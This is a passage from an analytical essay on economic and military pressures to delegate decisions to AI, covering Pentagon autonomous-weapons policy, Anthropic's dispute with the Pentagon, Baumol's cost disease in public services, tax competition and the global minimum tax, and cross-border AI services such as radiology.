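The Pentagon may now weaken its directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump told it to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No new version appears to have come out by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire, and that allies might respond to an accident by closing their bases to American forces. Military rivalry does not always favour more delegation, because a weapon that hits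 the wrong people can lose a country the war.

Congress, by contrast, has moved to limit delegation. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to set a stricter limit than the government's. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said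 that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but he did not rule them out permanently.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to accept his terms. It refused, and he declared Claude a risk to the department's supply chain, which barred military contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. The department had issued designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

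The Pentagon had other suppliers. It had already announced in January that its networks would offer Grok, and OpenAI reached an agreement just after Anthropic's deadline passed. Similarly, when Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its staff protested, other companies took over the work. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. One company's refusal can slow a military down for some months, but it is unlikely to limit it for long when domestic competitors can sell it nearly the same thing. A law that bound all suppliers would solve that problem, but it would not remove the pressure to compete with a foreign rival.

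### Why nuclear command is different

Launching nuclear weapons is the military decision with the highest stakes, but it is not the one under the strongest pressure to be delegated. A country whose submarines can retaliate after a first strike does not have to fire within minutes, so it gains little by letting a machine decide, and it could be destroyed in a war started by a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a mistake.

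The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so without waiting for Russia or China, because they gave up little by accepting the limit. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, by the White House's account, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That statement includes no inspections or penalties. It also doesn't rule out AI that detects launches or advises a president who has ten minutes to choose, and advice under such pressure could determine the decision.

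### Has any state held back alone?

Diplomacy on autonomous weapons has mostly led to further talks. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules at a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. They agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. China has supported banning a narrow class of autonomous weapons, limited to those that nobody can stop once they start, which few armies would want.

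About 30 countries have called for a complete ban on autonomous weapons, and in 2018 Belgium's parliament asked its armed forces never to use killer robots. These positions are easy to take for countries that have no such weapons or that rely on a stronger ally. No major military power has given up autonomous weapons unilaterally.

The history of landmine bans suggests that states might abandon a limit when the threat to them grows. Belgium banned anti-personnel mines in 1995, two years before most of the world's states agreed on a treaty against them. But by early 2026 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left that treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. These democracies had kept the limit for years, but dropped it when they seemed likely to lose territory by keeping it, a risk that benefits offices don't face.

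### Does military adoption spread to civil government?

Shared suppliers are one way military pressure could reach civilian agencies. When Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, Trump ordered every federal agency, including civilian ones, to stop using its products, though a judge blocked the order a month later. Trump's June memorandum also directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with his policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum covers agencies that process government data as well as the armed forces. A dispute about weapons can therefore change which AI a civilian office may buy, and on what terms, but it does not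 determine whether that office lets the AI rule on a claim.

Civil offices also do not need armies to bring them AI. A tax agency could still subscribe to a chatbot if every army stopped using the technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that private companies were doing much of the work on AI. The Pentagon's 30-day rule supports his claim, since it has the military trying to keep up with products that any office can already buy.

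Military equipment has spread before to policing, a sheltered domain. Since the 1990s the Pentagon has given American police forces surplus gear, including armoured vehicles, that originally cost more than $7 billion. The gear was free, and many police chiefs wanted it. President Obama restricted the programme in 2015, and Trump lifted the restrictions in 2017. Competition with foreign police forces played no part in either decision.

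Budgets probably link military competition to civilian delegation more strongly than suppliers do. In 2025 most NATO members agreed to raise their target for core defence spending from 2 percent of GDP to 3.5 percent by 2035. In the invented example of a public administration, AI could save 2 percent of GDP by year ten, more than enough to cover the increase. A finance minister who has to find the money for it has a new reason to automate benefit appeals, even though doing so does not directly help national defence. The pressure is real, but a parliament could instead raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending. Nobody seems to have compared countries that are rearming quickly, such as Poland, with similar countries that are not, to see whether civil offices delegate more in the first group yet.

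## Rising wage costs and the pressure on public budgets

Public services can become more expensive simply because other parts of the economy become more productive. Aukrust's model showed this effect, known as cost disease, in Norway, but the American economist William Baumol had already published a more general account.

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, distinguishes work where labour is only a means of making a product from work where the labour is itself what people want. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into making it, so factories can keep cutting the hours. But a teacher's time is a large part of what pupils get, and parents worry if a class grows to 50. However rich a country becomes, a half-hour piece for five horns still takes two and a half hours of musicians' time.

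In the model, output per worker stays constant in a slow sector and grows at a rate r in a fast one:

Y₁ = aL₁ and Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)

Y is output, L is the number of workers, t is time, and a and b are constants. Baumol assumes that wages are the only cost, and that everyone earns the same wage, which also grows at the rate r. A unit from the fast sector then always costs the same, because higher productivity cancels out higher pay. The slow sector has no such offset, so its relative cost is

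C₁/C₂ = (b/a)e^(rt)

which grows without limit. The wage cancels out of this ratio, so the relative cost rises even if workers win smaller raises, as long as pay in the two sectors moves together.

The future of a service whose productivity grows slowly depends on demand. If people buy less of it as its price rises, it may nearly vanish, as stately homes with large staffs did. If they keep buying it in the same proportion to everything else, it absorbs a growing share of the workforce, and the economy's growth rate falls towards zero. Baumol was thinking of American cities, which spent most of their money on schools, police, hospitals and social services. He expected their budgets to keep rising even without waste or corruption.

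The model contains no foreign trade. When factories become more productive, schools become relatively more expensive, whether the factories compete with foreign rivals or only with one another. Cost disease therefore puts indirect international pressure on schools only to the extent that foreign competition makes exposed industries more productive.

### Twenty-five years at American growth rates

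Between 1998 and 2023, output per worker in the United States grew by just under 3 percent a year in tradable sectors and by 0.7 percent in nontradable ones, according to Azenui and colleagues. If wages in both follow the faster rate, the relative cost of a unit of the slow service after 25 years is

(1.03/1.007)²⁵ ≈ 1.76

times what it was, an increase of about 76 percent. Suppose public services start at 20 percent of a country's spending and grow in step with everything else it produces. Their share of spending becomes

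(0.20 × 1.76) / (0.20 × 1.76 + 0.80) ≈ 31 percent.

The country can afford this because productivity has risen in both sectors, giving it about 82 percent more public services per worker and 82 percent more of everything else. But taxpayers fund the services, and a government has to win elections while raising their contribution from 20 to 31 percent of spending.

Cost disease also makes limiting delegation to AI more expensive, even if AI never improves. In a hypothetical country whose public administration costs 8 percent of GDP, the same growth rates would raise that cost to about 13 percent after 25 years. If AI could save a quarter of it, the saving lost to the limit would grow from 2 to 3.3 percent of GDP.

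These figures probably overstate the rise, because American wages did not keep up with output per worker in the fastest sectors. Azenui and colleagues found that wages fell relative to output per worker, from 71 percent in 1998 to 38 percent in 2023 in manufacturing, and from 193 percent in 2000 to 49 percent in computer systems design. If pay everywhere rises by 1.5 percent a year, and firms in the fast sector keep the rest of their gains as profit instead of cutting prices, the relative price of the slow service rises by only about 22 percent and its share of spending reaches 23 percent. Baumol could ignore this possibility because his model has no profits.

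### What a government can do

A government facing the full 76 percent has four basic options, and most governments mix them.

| Option | Result after 25 years in the example |
|---|---|
| Higher taxes | Services grow by 82 percent per worker, and their share of spending rises from 20 to 31 percent |
| Less service | The share stays at 20 percent, but services grow by only 19 percent while other output more than doubles |
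| Lower relative pay | The share stays at 20 percent and services grow by 82 percent, but their staff earn 43 percent less than similar workers elsewhere |
| Automation | The share stays at 20 percent and pay keeps up, but each unit of service must take 43 percent less labour than it otherwise would |

When a public service provides less, people often wait longer for it. *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Large and Wain, 2026), gives some British examples. The backlog of criminal cases in the Crown Court of England and Wales rose from about 39,000 in 2018 to almost 77,000, and the number of people waiting for a decision on a disability benefit rose from about 317,000 in April 2019 to 827,000. Cost disease is only one possible cause, but backlogs this large make it harder to defend a rule that only a person may decide cases and claims.

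Holding down pay can work for a few years, until staff leave for better-paid jobs. Baumol thought it very unlikely that a government could isolate its labour market and keep wages there constant.

Automation is attractive because it seems to spare both taxpayers and staff, but a one-off saving would offset rising costs only for a time. At the American rates, a saving of 25 percent would offset less than thirteen years of cost disease. To offset it for longer, AI would have to keep raising the productivity of public services.

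How much AI can ease the pressure on public budgets depends on Baumol's distinction between labour as a means and labour as the service itself. An applicant for a building permit mostly wants a quick and correct answer, so AI could make productivity in the permit office grow quickly instead of slowly. Someone appealing against the loss of a benefit may also want a person to listen. A law that requires a human decision makes the decision-maker's attention part of the service, and voters who want the law have to accept that the service will become more expensive relative to other goods and services.

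### How strong is the disease?

The economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions in 2008, using data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. As Baumol predicted, prices rose faster where productivity grew slowly. But real output grew faster in the more productive industries, so people did not buy in fixed proportions. Nordhaus estimated that the changing mix of industries had slowed annual productivity growth by slightly more than half a percentage point.

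Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, in *Productivity growth in Europe*, repeated the tests in January 2026 with European data from 1995 to 2020. When an industry's output per hour grew by one percentage point less, its prices grew by about 0.18 points more, or 0.41 points more in six of the richer countries. In Baumol's model the difference would be a full point. (They give Nordhaus's estimate as half a point in one place and 0.05 points in another.) The European figures may understate Baumol's cost disease, because the tests control for each industry's average, which removes the lasting gap he had in mind between industries such as hospitals and car plants. The evidence on whether wages rise uniformly across industries was inconclusive.

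Hennessy and colleagues did not find that changes in the mix of industries had slowed Europe's overall productivity growth. Holding each industry's share of the economy at its 1995 level hardly changed their result. Duernecker used data going back to the 1970s and found that the shift towards services had strongly reduced productivity growth in most European countries. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, also find that this shift played an important part in America's postwar productivity slowdown. The difference in periods may explain much of the disagreement, since the mix of European industries changed little after 1995.

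A finance minister has more reason to worry about prices than about the growth rate, and the American and European tests give similar results on prices. Hennessy and colleagues add that ageing could substantially strain public finances even if it has little effect on overall productivity.

This evidence is weakest for government itself, because most public services have no market price. Statisticians often value a service at what it costs to provide, so its measured productivity can hardly grow, whatever the staff achieve. In *Measuring up*, Parker (2026) gives the example of British education. If the country spends £30 billion on schools, valuing the schooling at £30 billion does not show whether the schools are any good. Britain's statistics office therefore also counts things such as knee operations and adjusts for how patients fare. Where statisticians still rely on cost, an office that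 used AI to do the same work with half the staff could appear to be producing half as much.

### The savings that AI is supposed to bring

Large and Wain cite Baumol and argue that AI would let public services do more without hiring in proportion. They point out that inputs to British public services rose by almost 25 percent between 2019 and 2024, while output rose by only 14 percent. That gap is a good reason to want reform, but cost disease would not explain it if the inputs are measured in real terms. Cost disease makes an hour of a nurse's time more expensive, whereas these figures suggest that services used more hours and materials per unit of output.

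The Tony Blair Institute and the AI company Faculty estimate that AI could save the UK public sector £40 billion a year. According to Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025), they seem to have taken the £176 billion a year that Britain spent on public-sector staff, estimated that AI could save about a third of it (£58 billion), and subtracted development costs.

The government estimates that digital technology in general could save up to £45 billion a year, including £36 billion from simplifying and automating work. A minister repeated this estimate in a written answer to the House of Lords in May 2026, along with an initial finding that AI could cut baseline spending by 31 percent. In the answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), the minister calls this "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving".

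Public-sector staff costs have since reached £260 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key*. If the whole £45 billion came out of these costs, they would fall by 17 percent, enough to offset about eight years of cost disease at the American rates.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation where Parker works, doubts that such estimates are sound enough to guide spending. Its researchers found that studies rarely count a system's lifetime costs and that AI companies influence much of the research. Some studies ask people how much time AI saved them without letting them answer that a task took longer. Others break jobs into tasks and have an AI judge which ones AI could do. A British government trial with 20,000 officials also relied on participants' own reports of their savings.

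Saving staff time may also not reduce spending. Social workers told the institute that AI transcription could leave them more time for the families they work with, while some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. Higher caseloads could save money at first, but the council would lose some of those savings if exhausted staff quit and it had to replace them.

The UK Department for Business and Trade looked for such gains when it evaluated Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Staff saved a little time on most tasks, especially writing, but scheduling and making images took longer. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. AI agents can now do far more than that assistant could, so the result is weak evidence of what they could save. But it is still a reason for a finance ministry to check whether an office produces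 more before cutting its budget.

Some departments would find that hard. The National Audit Office's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* (September 2025) found that some knew what a service cost in total but not which steps made it expensive. The Productivity Institute's *An Old Challenge in the New Era* blames weak skills and organisation more than the technology, and cites the Post Office's Horizon system and the health service's failed national IT programme. The audit office plans to examine whether AI is producing the expected benefits, according to Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*.

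British budget plans already assume savings. Each department has identified savings of at least 5 percent over the three years to 2028–29 (Markson 2026, *Government efficiency plans could be more ambitious, says NAO boss*). The government has since promised a further £2.8 billion in 2028–29, rising to £4.9 billion two years later. These savings need not all come from AI. But if a department loses the money before its new system works, it may have to delegate more to AI than it intended, because it can no longer pay the people who were supposed to check the results.

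### When there is nobody left to review

Something like this may be happening at the US Department of Agriculture. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security there, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would give the tools only minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only if the agency had analysed its networks, managed the risks well and kept monitoring them. At the same conference, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

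Rojas is one official, and he was talking about IT rather than farm loans or food benefits. The cuts also resulted more from the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce than from rising wages. But his reason for giving up human review is worrying, because he said that the department no longer had the resources, not that the tools had become reliable enough to go unchecked.

The time AI saves may be much smaller than the cuts. A State Department official at the conference estimated that the department's chatbot saved people about two hours a week on average. That is 5 percent of a 40-hour week, which would offset little more than two years of cost disease at the American rates.

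A legislature that wants human review to last must therefore fund the reviewers as well as require their signatures. It could cap the number of cases a referee may decide in a day, much as some school systems cap class sizes. Officials then could not quietly reduce review to a formality by leaving posts empty. A future government could still repeal the cap, and the cost of obeying it would be easy to see in the budget.

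### If AI holds wages down

AI could also weaken cost disease. If exporters and banks replace staff with AI, their productivity rises but their pay may stop rising, and some of the people they lay off will look for public-sector jobs. A former bank clerk could learn to process benefit claims fairly quickly, but care homes that need trained nurses would benefit less. If real pay stayed flat for 25 years while public-service productivity rose by 0.7 percent a year, a unit of service would cost about 16 percent less by the end.

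Easier hiring would also reduce the pressure to automate. Azenui and colleagues think a plentiful supply of workers in American health care and education after the 2008 financial crisis probably weakened employers' incentive to adopt labour-saving technology.

Governments rely heavily on taxing wages. In a hypothetical country, 100 workers each earn $50,000 and pay 30 percent of it in tax. Twenty of them work for the government, which collects $1.5 million, spends $1 million on its staff and has $500,000 left for everything else. If AI replaces ten workers in exposed firms, and competition for the remaining jobs lowers everyone's pay by 10 percent, the government's payroll falls by $100,000 but its revenue falls by $285,000. This leaves it $185,000 worse off before it pays any unemployment benefits.

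A fall in pay across the economy would worsen this government's budget even if nobody lost a job. The government would save only on its own staff, who earn 20 percent of all wages, but it would lose tax revenue equal to 30 percent of the total fall in pay. Lower pay helps a budget only where the public payroll's share of all wages is larger than the tax rate on wages, and in most rich countries it is smaller.

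The population as a whole might still be much better off. Coey (2025) points out that when AI makes some products extremely cheap, they become a tiny share of total spending, so measured growth can stall even as people consume far more of them. But the government needs money to pay a judge, and it cannot easily tax free legal advice from a chatbot. In this example, much of the money has moved from wages to profits. Private employers pay $850,000 less in wages, and if they keep all of that as profit, the government needs to collect about 22 percent of it to close the gap.

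## Mobile capital and the tax base

A government that loses wage taxes to AI could try to replace them by taxing profits, but capital can leave a country more easily than nurses can. A manufacturer can build its next factory abroad, and a software company may only have to register its patents there. Foreign competition might therefore reach a benefits office through the tax system:

1. Investors can move capital, or the profits it earns, to another country.
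2. Governments tax capital less in order to keep it.
3. Budgets tighten, because other taxes do not make up the difference.
4. Agencies replace staff with AI to save money.

### Why governments might tax capital too little

Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, developed a standard model of tax competition. They imagine a country of many identical towns that tax capital to pay for public services. The country has a fixed amount of capital, but investors can move it freely, so it earns the same return after tax everywhere. Each town is too small to affect that return, and it expects to lose some capital if it raises its tax. It therefore stops adding services at the point where

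value to residents of the last €1 of services = 1 / (1 − Tφ/K)

Here T is the tax on each unit of capital, K is the amount of capital in the town, and φ is how much capital the town expects to lose for each €1 increase in T.

Suppose a town has a million units of capital, taxes each at €1, and expects to lose 2,000 units if it raises the tax by one cent. The increase would cost residents about €10,000 in income from their land but raise only about €8,000 in revenue. The town will go ahead only if residents value each €1 of services at €1.25 or more.

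Every town reasons this way, so they all provide too few services. But if they all raised the tax together, no capital would move, because no other town would offer a better return. A treaty could therefore help countries tax capital, even if a country needs no treaty to keep human officials in its planning office.

The shortage of services arises only because the model limits the other tax available, a flat charge on each resident. Without that limit, a town would stop taxing capital and fund the right amount of services with the flat charge. Real governments can tax wages, consumption and land, which are harder to move than capital. They can therefore cut taxes on capital without cutting services, if voters agree to pay more.

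Countries also differ in size, and a large country is less likely to drive firms away by raising taxes, since many need to be there to serve its customers. According to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, the worldwide average corporate tax rate is 23.58 percent when all countries are weighted equally and 26.04 percent when larger economies are given more weight. This is consistent with the theory, though large countries might have higher rates for other reasons.

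### What happened to rates and revenue

Governments seem to compete on corporate taxes. Heimberger's *Corporate tax competition* combined 604 estimates from 33 studies and found that governments set these taxes partly in response to one another, although the results varied with the researchers' data and methods.

The average corporate tax rate also fell, from 28.0 percent in 2000 to 21.7 percent in 2019, across the countries that negotiate tax rules through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies (OECD, *Corporate tax revenues rise as global corporate tax rates continue to stabilise*, 2025). It has stayed at about 21.2 percent since 2020 (OECD, *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise*, 2026).

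A cut of that size, about a quarter, would be painful but manageable if nothing else changed. The average OECD country collects 3.8 percent of GDP in corporate tax and 33.7 percent in all taxes. Losing a quarter of its corporate tax would cost it 0.95 percent of GDP, or 2.8 percent of its tax revenue. That is a little less than half of what AI could save by year ten in the example of the hypothetical public administration.

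Corporate tax revenue rose from an average of 2.5 percent of GDP in 2000 to 3.5 percent in 2023 across 135 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues*. Because rates fell by a quarter, the profits that governments taxed must have grown by roughly 85 percent relative to GDP. Profits may have risen, more businesses may have become companies, or governments may have removed deductions. Poorer countries also account for a good deal of the rise in the average. In low-income countries, corporate tax rose from 0.8 to 3.1 percent of GDP, while in high-income countries it has generally stayed at 10 to 12 percent of all tax revenue.

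Tax competition therefore appears to have lowered rates without, so far, depleting the budgets of rich democracies. It may still have cost them some revenue. At 2000 tax rates, 2023 profits would have yielded additional revenue of about 1.1 percent of GDP, although higher rates might have driven some of those profits away.

### The global minimum tax

Multinationals often move profits on paper while their factories and customers stay where they are. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (2025) cites an estimate by Wier and Zucman that multinationals shift about 37 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens, more than double the share in the early 1990s.

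In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, that country can collect the €10 million needed to reach the minimum. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and if that country does not, other countries where the group operates can. A tax haven therefore gains little by offering a rate below 15 percent. By the Tax Foundation's count, 12 countries, including Bermuda and the Bahamas, have adopted only the rule that lets them collect the missing tax themselves.

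The agreement has a large gap, however. In January 2026 the countries negotiating through the OECD agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries would charge on profits earned outside their borders. These groups still owe any top-up tax that a low-tax country charges on profits earned there, and the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. But many of the leading AI companies are American, so the exemption covers some of the profits that other governments would most like to tax.

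The minimum tax also exempts a modest return on payroll, buildings and equipment, so countries can still use low taxes to attract a real factory or data centre. As *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* points out, governments agreed to reduce profit shifting but never agreed to a general limit on competition over real economic activity.

### Why open economies often have larger governments

Rodrik (1998), in *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, found that countries more exposed to trade had larger governments. This held among both rich and poor countries and for most measures of government spending. It is the opposite of what we would expect if international competition deprived governments of revenue.

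Rodrik's explanation is that voters want protection from risk. When the world price of copper falls, public spending can support households in a country that depends on copper exports. The relationship between openness and government size was strongest in countries where export prices moved most unpredictably relative to import prices. An earlier version of *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* reports that once Rodrik accounted for the interaction between openness and this risk, openness by itself was no longer associated with larger government. This supports the explanation, because trade that brings little risk should create little demand for protection.

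Country size may also explain why more open economies have larger governments. Alesina and Wacziarg (1997), in *Openness, Country Size and the Government*, showed that small countries trade more and have larger public sectors relative to GDP. A small country has to import much of what it uses, and it has fewer taxpayers to share the cost of a parliament or a tax office. Openness and large government could therefore occur together without either causing the other. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019) supports a narrower version of Rodrik's claim, in which trade goes with larger government if export prices are volatile and the country is a democracy. Voters who want protection from this volatility can then get it.

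Rodrik measured trade, though, and a country can trade freely while its capital stays at home. He himself argued in *Trade, social insurance, and the limits to globalization* (1997) that economic integration makes people want more social insurance but also makes the tax base "footloose", so governments find that insurance harder to pay for. His findings are a good reason to doubt that openness must shrink the state, but they are weaker evidence about a future in which most income goes to owners who can move it.

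### If income moves from wages to capital

AI could bring that future closer. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could collect by taxing wages:

maximum wage tax revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes reduce their pay. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets a third of all income, the maximum is 50 percent of output. If capital gets 90 percent, it is 9.5 percent. Both maximums require tax rates that few voters would accept, but the drop between them shows how far wage taxes could shrink in importance. The government need not be poorer in absolute terms. If AI made output ten times larger, 9.5 percent of it would be almost twice as much money as 50 percent is now.

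Korinek and Lockwood's main remedy is to tax consumption. An investor who moves a data centre abroad still pays a consumption tax at home, and can escape it only by emigrating or shopping abroad. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to raise all its present tax revenue this way.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more extreme future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn, so that little of it is spent on consumption. Their simplest calculation then supports taxing AI capital at around 4 percent a year. But their model contains only one economy. With many countries, owners could avoid the tax by moving their servers, and governments would be tempted to undercut each other, like the towns in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model. They also discuss public investment funds, which might suit a small country better because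 it could buy shares in foreign AI companies without persuading them to relocate.

The paper *Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. An AI company would add, say, 10 percent to a customer's bill and pay it to the government of the country where the customer uses the service, so the company could not avoid the tax by moving its servers. Cloud providers would check how many tokens the company had sold, but there is not yet a reliable way to do this without access to the model's inner workings. A firm could escape the tax by running an open model on its own computers or by hiding its use of AI.

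The proposed token tax exempts AI that businesses buy as an input, as Korinek and Lockwood advise. This avoids discouraging investment, but a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would not pay the tax. Households would have to spend 9.5 percent of GDP on AI for a 10 percent token tax to make up for the loss of 0.95 percent of GDP in corporate tax. A country that acted alone might face retaliation, since the United States has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. *Position* therefore recommends that groups of countries adopt the tax together.

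### Paying foreign suppliers

A country can also lose part of its tax base without any of its own capital leaving. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) treats AI as an input that a country imports, like oil. In the paper's main model, both of the country's industries sell only at home, so neither has foreign rivals. Firms in one industry replace workers with AI from a foreign supplier, and the fees for it go abroad. The displaced workers crowd into the other industry, where their pay falls.

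The outcome depends largely on whether the supplier has competitors. A monopolist can charge for both access and use, and can raise one fee if the government caps the other. National income may then fall even though firms have become more efficient. Competition between suppliers makes such a fall less likely, as do open models that an office can run on its own machines.

Lost tax revenue also reduces what the government saves when a public office replaces staff with a foreign AI service. Suppose the office spends €1 million a year on caseworkers who pay 30 percent of their wages in tax, and the AI service could do the work for €750,000. The office's accounts would show a saving of €250,000. If half the caseworkers find equally well-paid jobs elsewhere, the treasury loses €150,000 in tax, leaving a net saving of €100,000. If none do, the treasury is €50,000 worse off, before paying any unemployment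 benefits. A finance ministry that counted only the office's own costs would therefore automate too readily.

Athey and Scott Morton suggest that governments could regulate fees and help displaced workers move into services such as health care and education. Moving workers this way would mean hiring more people in sheltered domains, at least in those where AI does less of the work.

### Do tight budgets lead offices to automate?

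The claim that tight budgets lead agencies to automate has the least support of any step in the chain. Neither Zodrow and Mieszkowski's theory nor Rodrik's work examines it, and automation is only one of several ways to balance a budget.

In *What Drives Public Employment?*, Rodrik finds that countries heavily exposed to external risk have more government employees, and argues that governments use secure public jobs to partly insure households against bad years in the world economy. Replacing those employees with software would remove some of that insurance. But this evidence predates modern AI, and a government that automated its offices could compensate by paying more generous benefits.

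South Africa's grant checks and the staff cuts at the US Department of Agriculture are examples of money or staffing affecting how much officials review, but no one has shown that mobile capital caused either.

Bond markets could apply pressure much faster than tax competition. In September 2022 Britain's government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Investors sold its bonds, its borrowing costs jumped, and it soon reversed most of the cuts. The investors' fears were about the budget and had nothing to do with how government offices made decisions, and they led to higher taxes than the government had planned. Lenders want a government to be able to repay them, and a tax increase can reassure them as well as automation can.

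Greece comes closer to the proposed chain. After it lost access to bond markets in 2010, its official lenders required it to cut public employment and expand electronic prescribing, which helped the state monitor what doctors prescribed. Doctors still decided what to prescribe, so Greece computerised the process without delegating the decision. For several years it replaced only a fraction of the public employees who left. New systems cost money before they save any, so a government that cannot borrow may leave posts empty long before it can afford an AI system to fill them.

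## Doctors, lawyers, teachers and drivers: local services that foreign AI can enter

Legal services, education and health care are among the least tradable sectors in the classification by Azenui and colleagues. AI could expose them to foreign competition by letting companies abroad serve people remotely. A patient in Lisbon who can describe a rash to software run from California, for example, has an alternative to the local doctor.

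Services cross borders in four ways, two of which matter most for AI. The General Agreement on Trade in Services, a treaty that binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), calls delivery from abroad over a network "cross-border supply". *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (WTO, 2013) gives medical advice and training at a distance as examples. The treaty calls opening a local branch or subsidiary "commercial presence". A foreign chatbot normally enters a market through cross-border supply, and a foreign driverless taxi company through commercial presence.

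The agreement leaves governments a lot of room to keep either out. It doesn't cover services that a government supplies non-commercially and without competitors, such as policing and tax administration. For other services, each member lists the sectors it will open and can attach conditions. In those sectors its licensing rules must be objective, transparent and no more burdensome than quality requires. A rule that a qualified person must sign every prescription, whoever supplies the software, could well pass that test. A member can also withdraw a promise to open a sector if it compensates the trading partners hurt by the withdrawal.

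### Why India did not take over American radiology

*Offshoring Radiology Services to India* (Levy and Yu, 2006) found only about fifteen Indian radiologists reading American scans. Radiology was then the standard example of a profession about to move abroad, because scans are digital files and a radiologist in Mumbai or Bangalore earned less than $35,000 a year, about an eighth of what an American radiologist earned.

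American rules kept out radiologists without American credentials. A radiologist had to have trained in an American hospital, passed American board exams, obtained a licence in the state where the patient was scanned and been accepted by the hospital there. Those who did not meet these requirements could not get malpractice insurance. One Indian firm offered preliminary overnight readings by fully trained Indian radiologists, which an American radiologist would repeat in the morning. The firm gave up after several months because it could not insure the Indian radiologists.

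The radiologists abroad were mostly Americans, or Indians who had trained in America and gone home. They covered nights for small hospitals that could not afford their own overnight radiologist. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, would not pay for a final reading done overseas. Arjun Kalyanpur, who pioneered overseas reading in Bangalore, told Diagnostic Imaging that it was simpler to send only preliminary reports than to sort the cases by insurer.

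Besides licences, a shortage of radiologists in India was an obstacle. The country had about 5,500 for more than a billion people, and its own hospitals were short of staff. Only 256 training places a year led to qualifications that other countries would recognise.

Levy and Yu predicted that computers would eventually threaten radiologists more than offshoring did. If people can describe a task in rules, they can send it abroad or program a machine to do it, but much of a radiologist's skill comes from having seen thousands of cases. By 2006 American regulators had approved only two programs that helped interpret scans. By the end of 2025 they had authorised about a thousand AI devices for radiology, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year, partly because demand for scans kept growing and partly because a licensed doctor still had to sign the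 report.

### When the remote worker is software

The economist Richard Baldwin once expected people working at a distance to cause more disruption than AI. In HuffPost's *Forget A.I. 'Remote Intelligence' Will Be Much More Disruptive*, he imagined a worker in Peru cleaning a hotel room in Manhattan by controlling a robot. His later estimates were much more modest. Baldwin and Dingel (2021), in *Telemigration and development*, studied "telemigration", which means working from home when home is abroad. They used a gravity equation, in which trade between two countries shrinks with the distance between them. For business services, they estimated that

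exports are proportional to distance^(−0.707)

They then asked what would happen if technology cut the effective distance by a quarter, which would put Bangalore about as far from Palo Alto as Taipei is. By their approximation, India's exports of these services to the United States would rise by 18 percent (the exact formula gives 23 percent). An 18 percent rise would add some 420,000 jobs to the existing 2.4 million or so, in a country with around half a billion workers.

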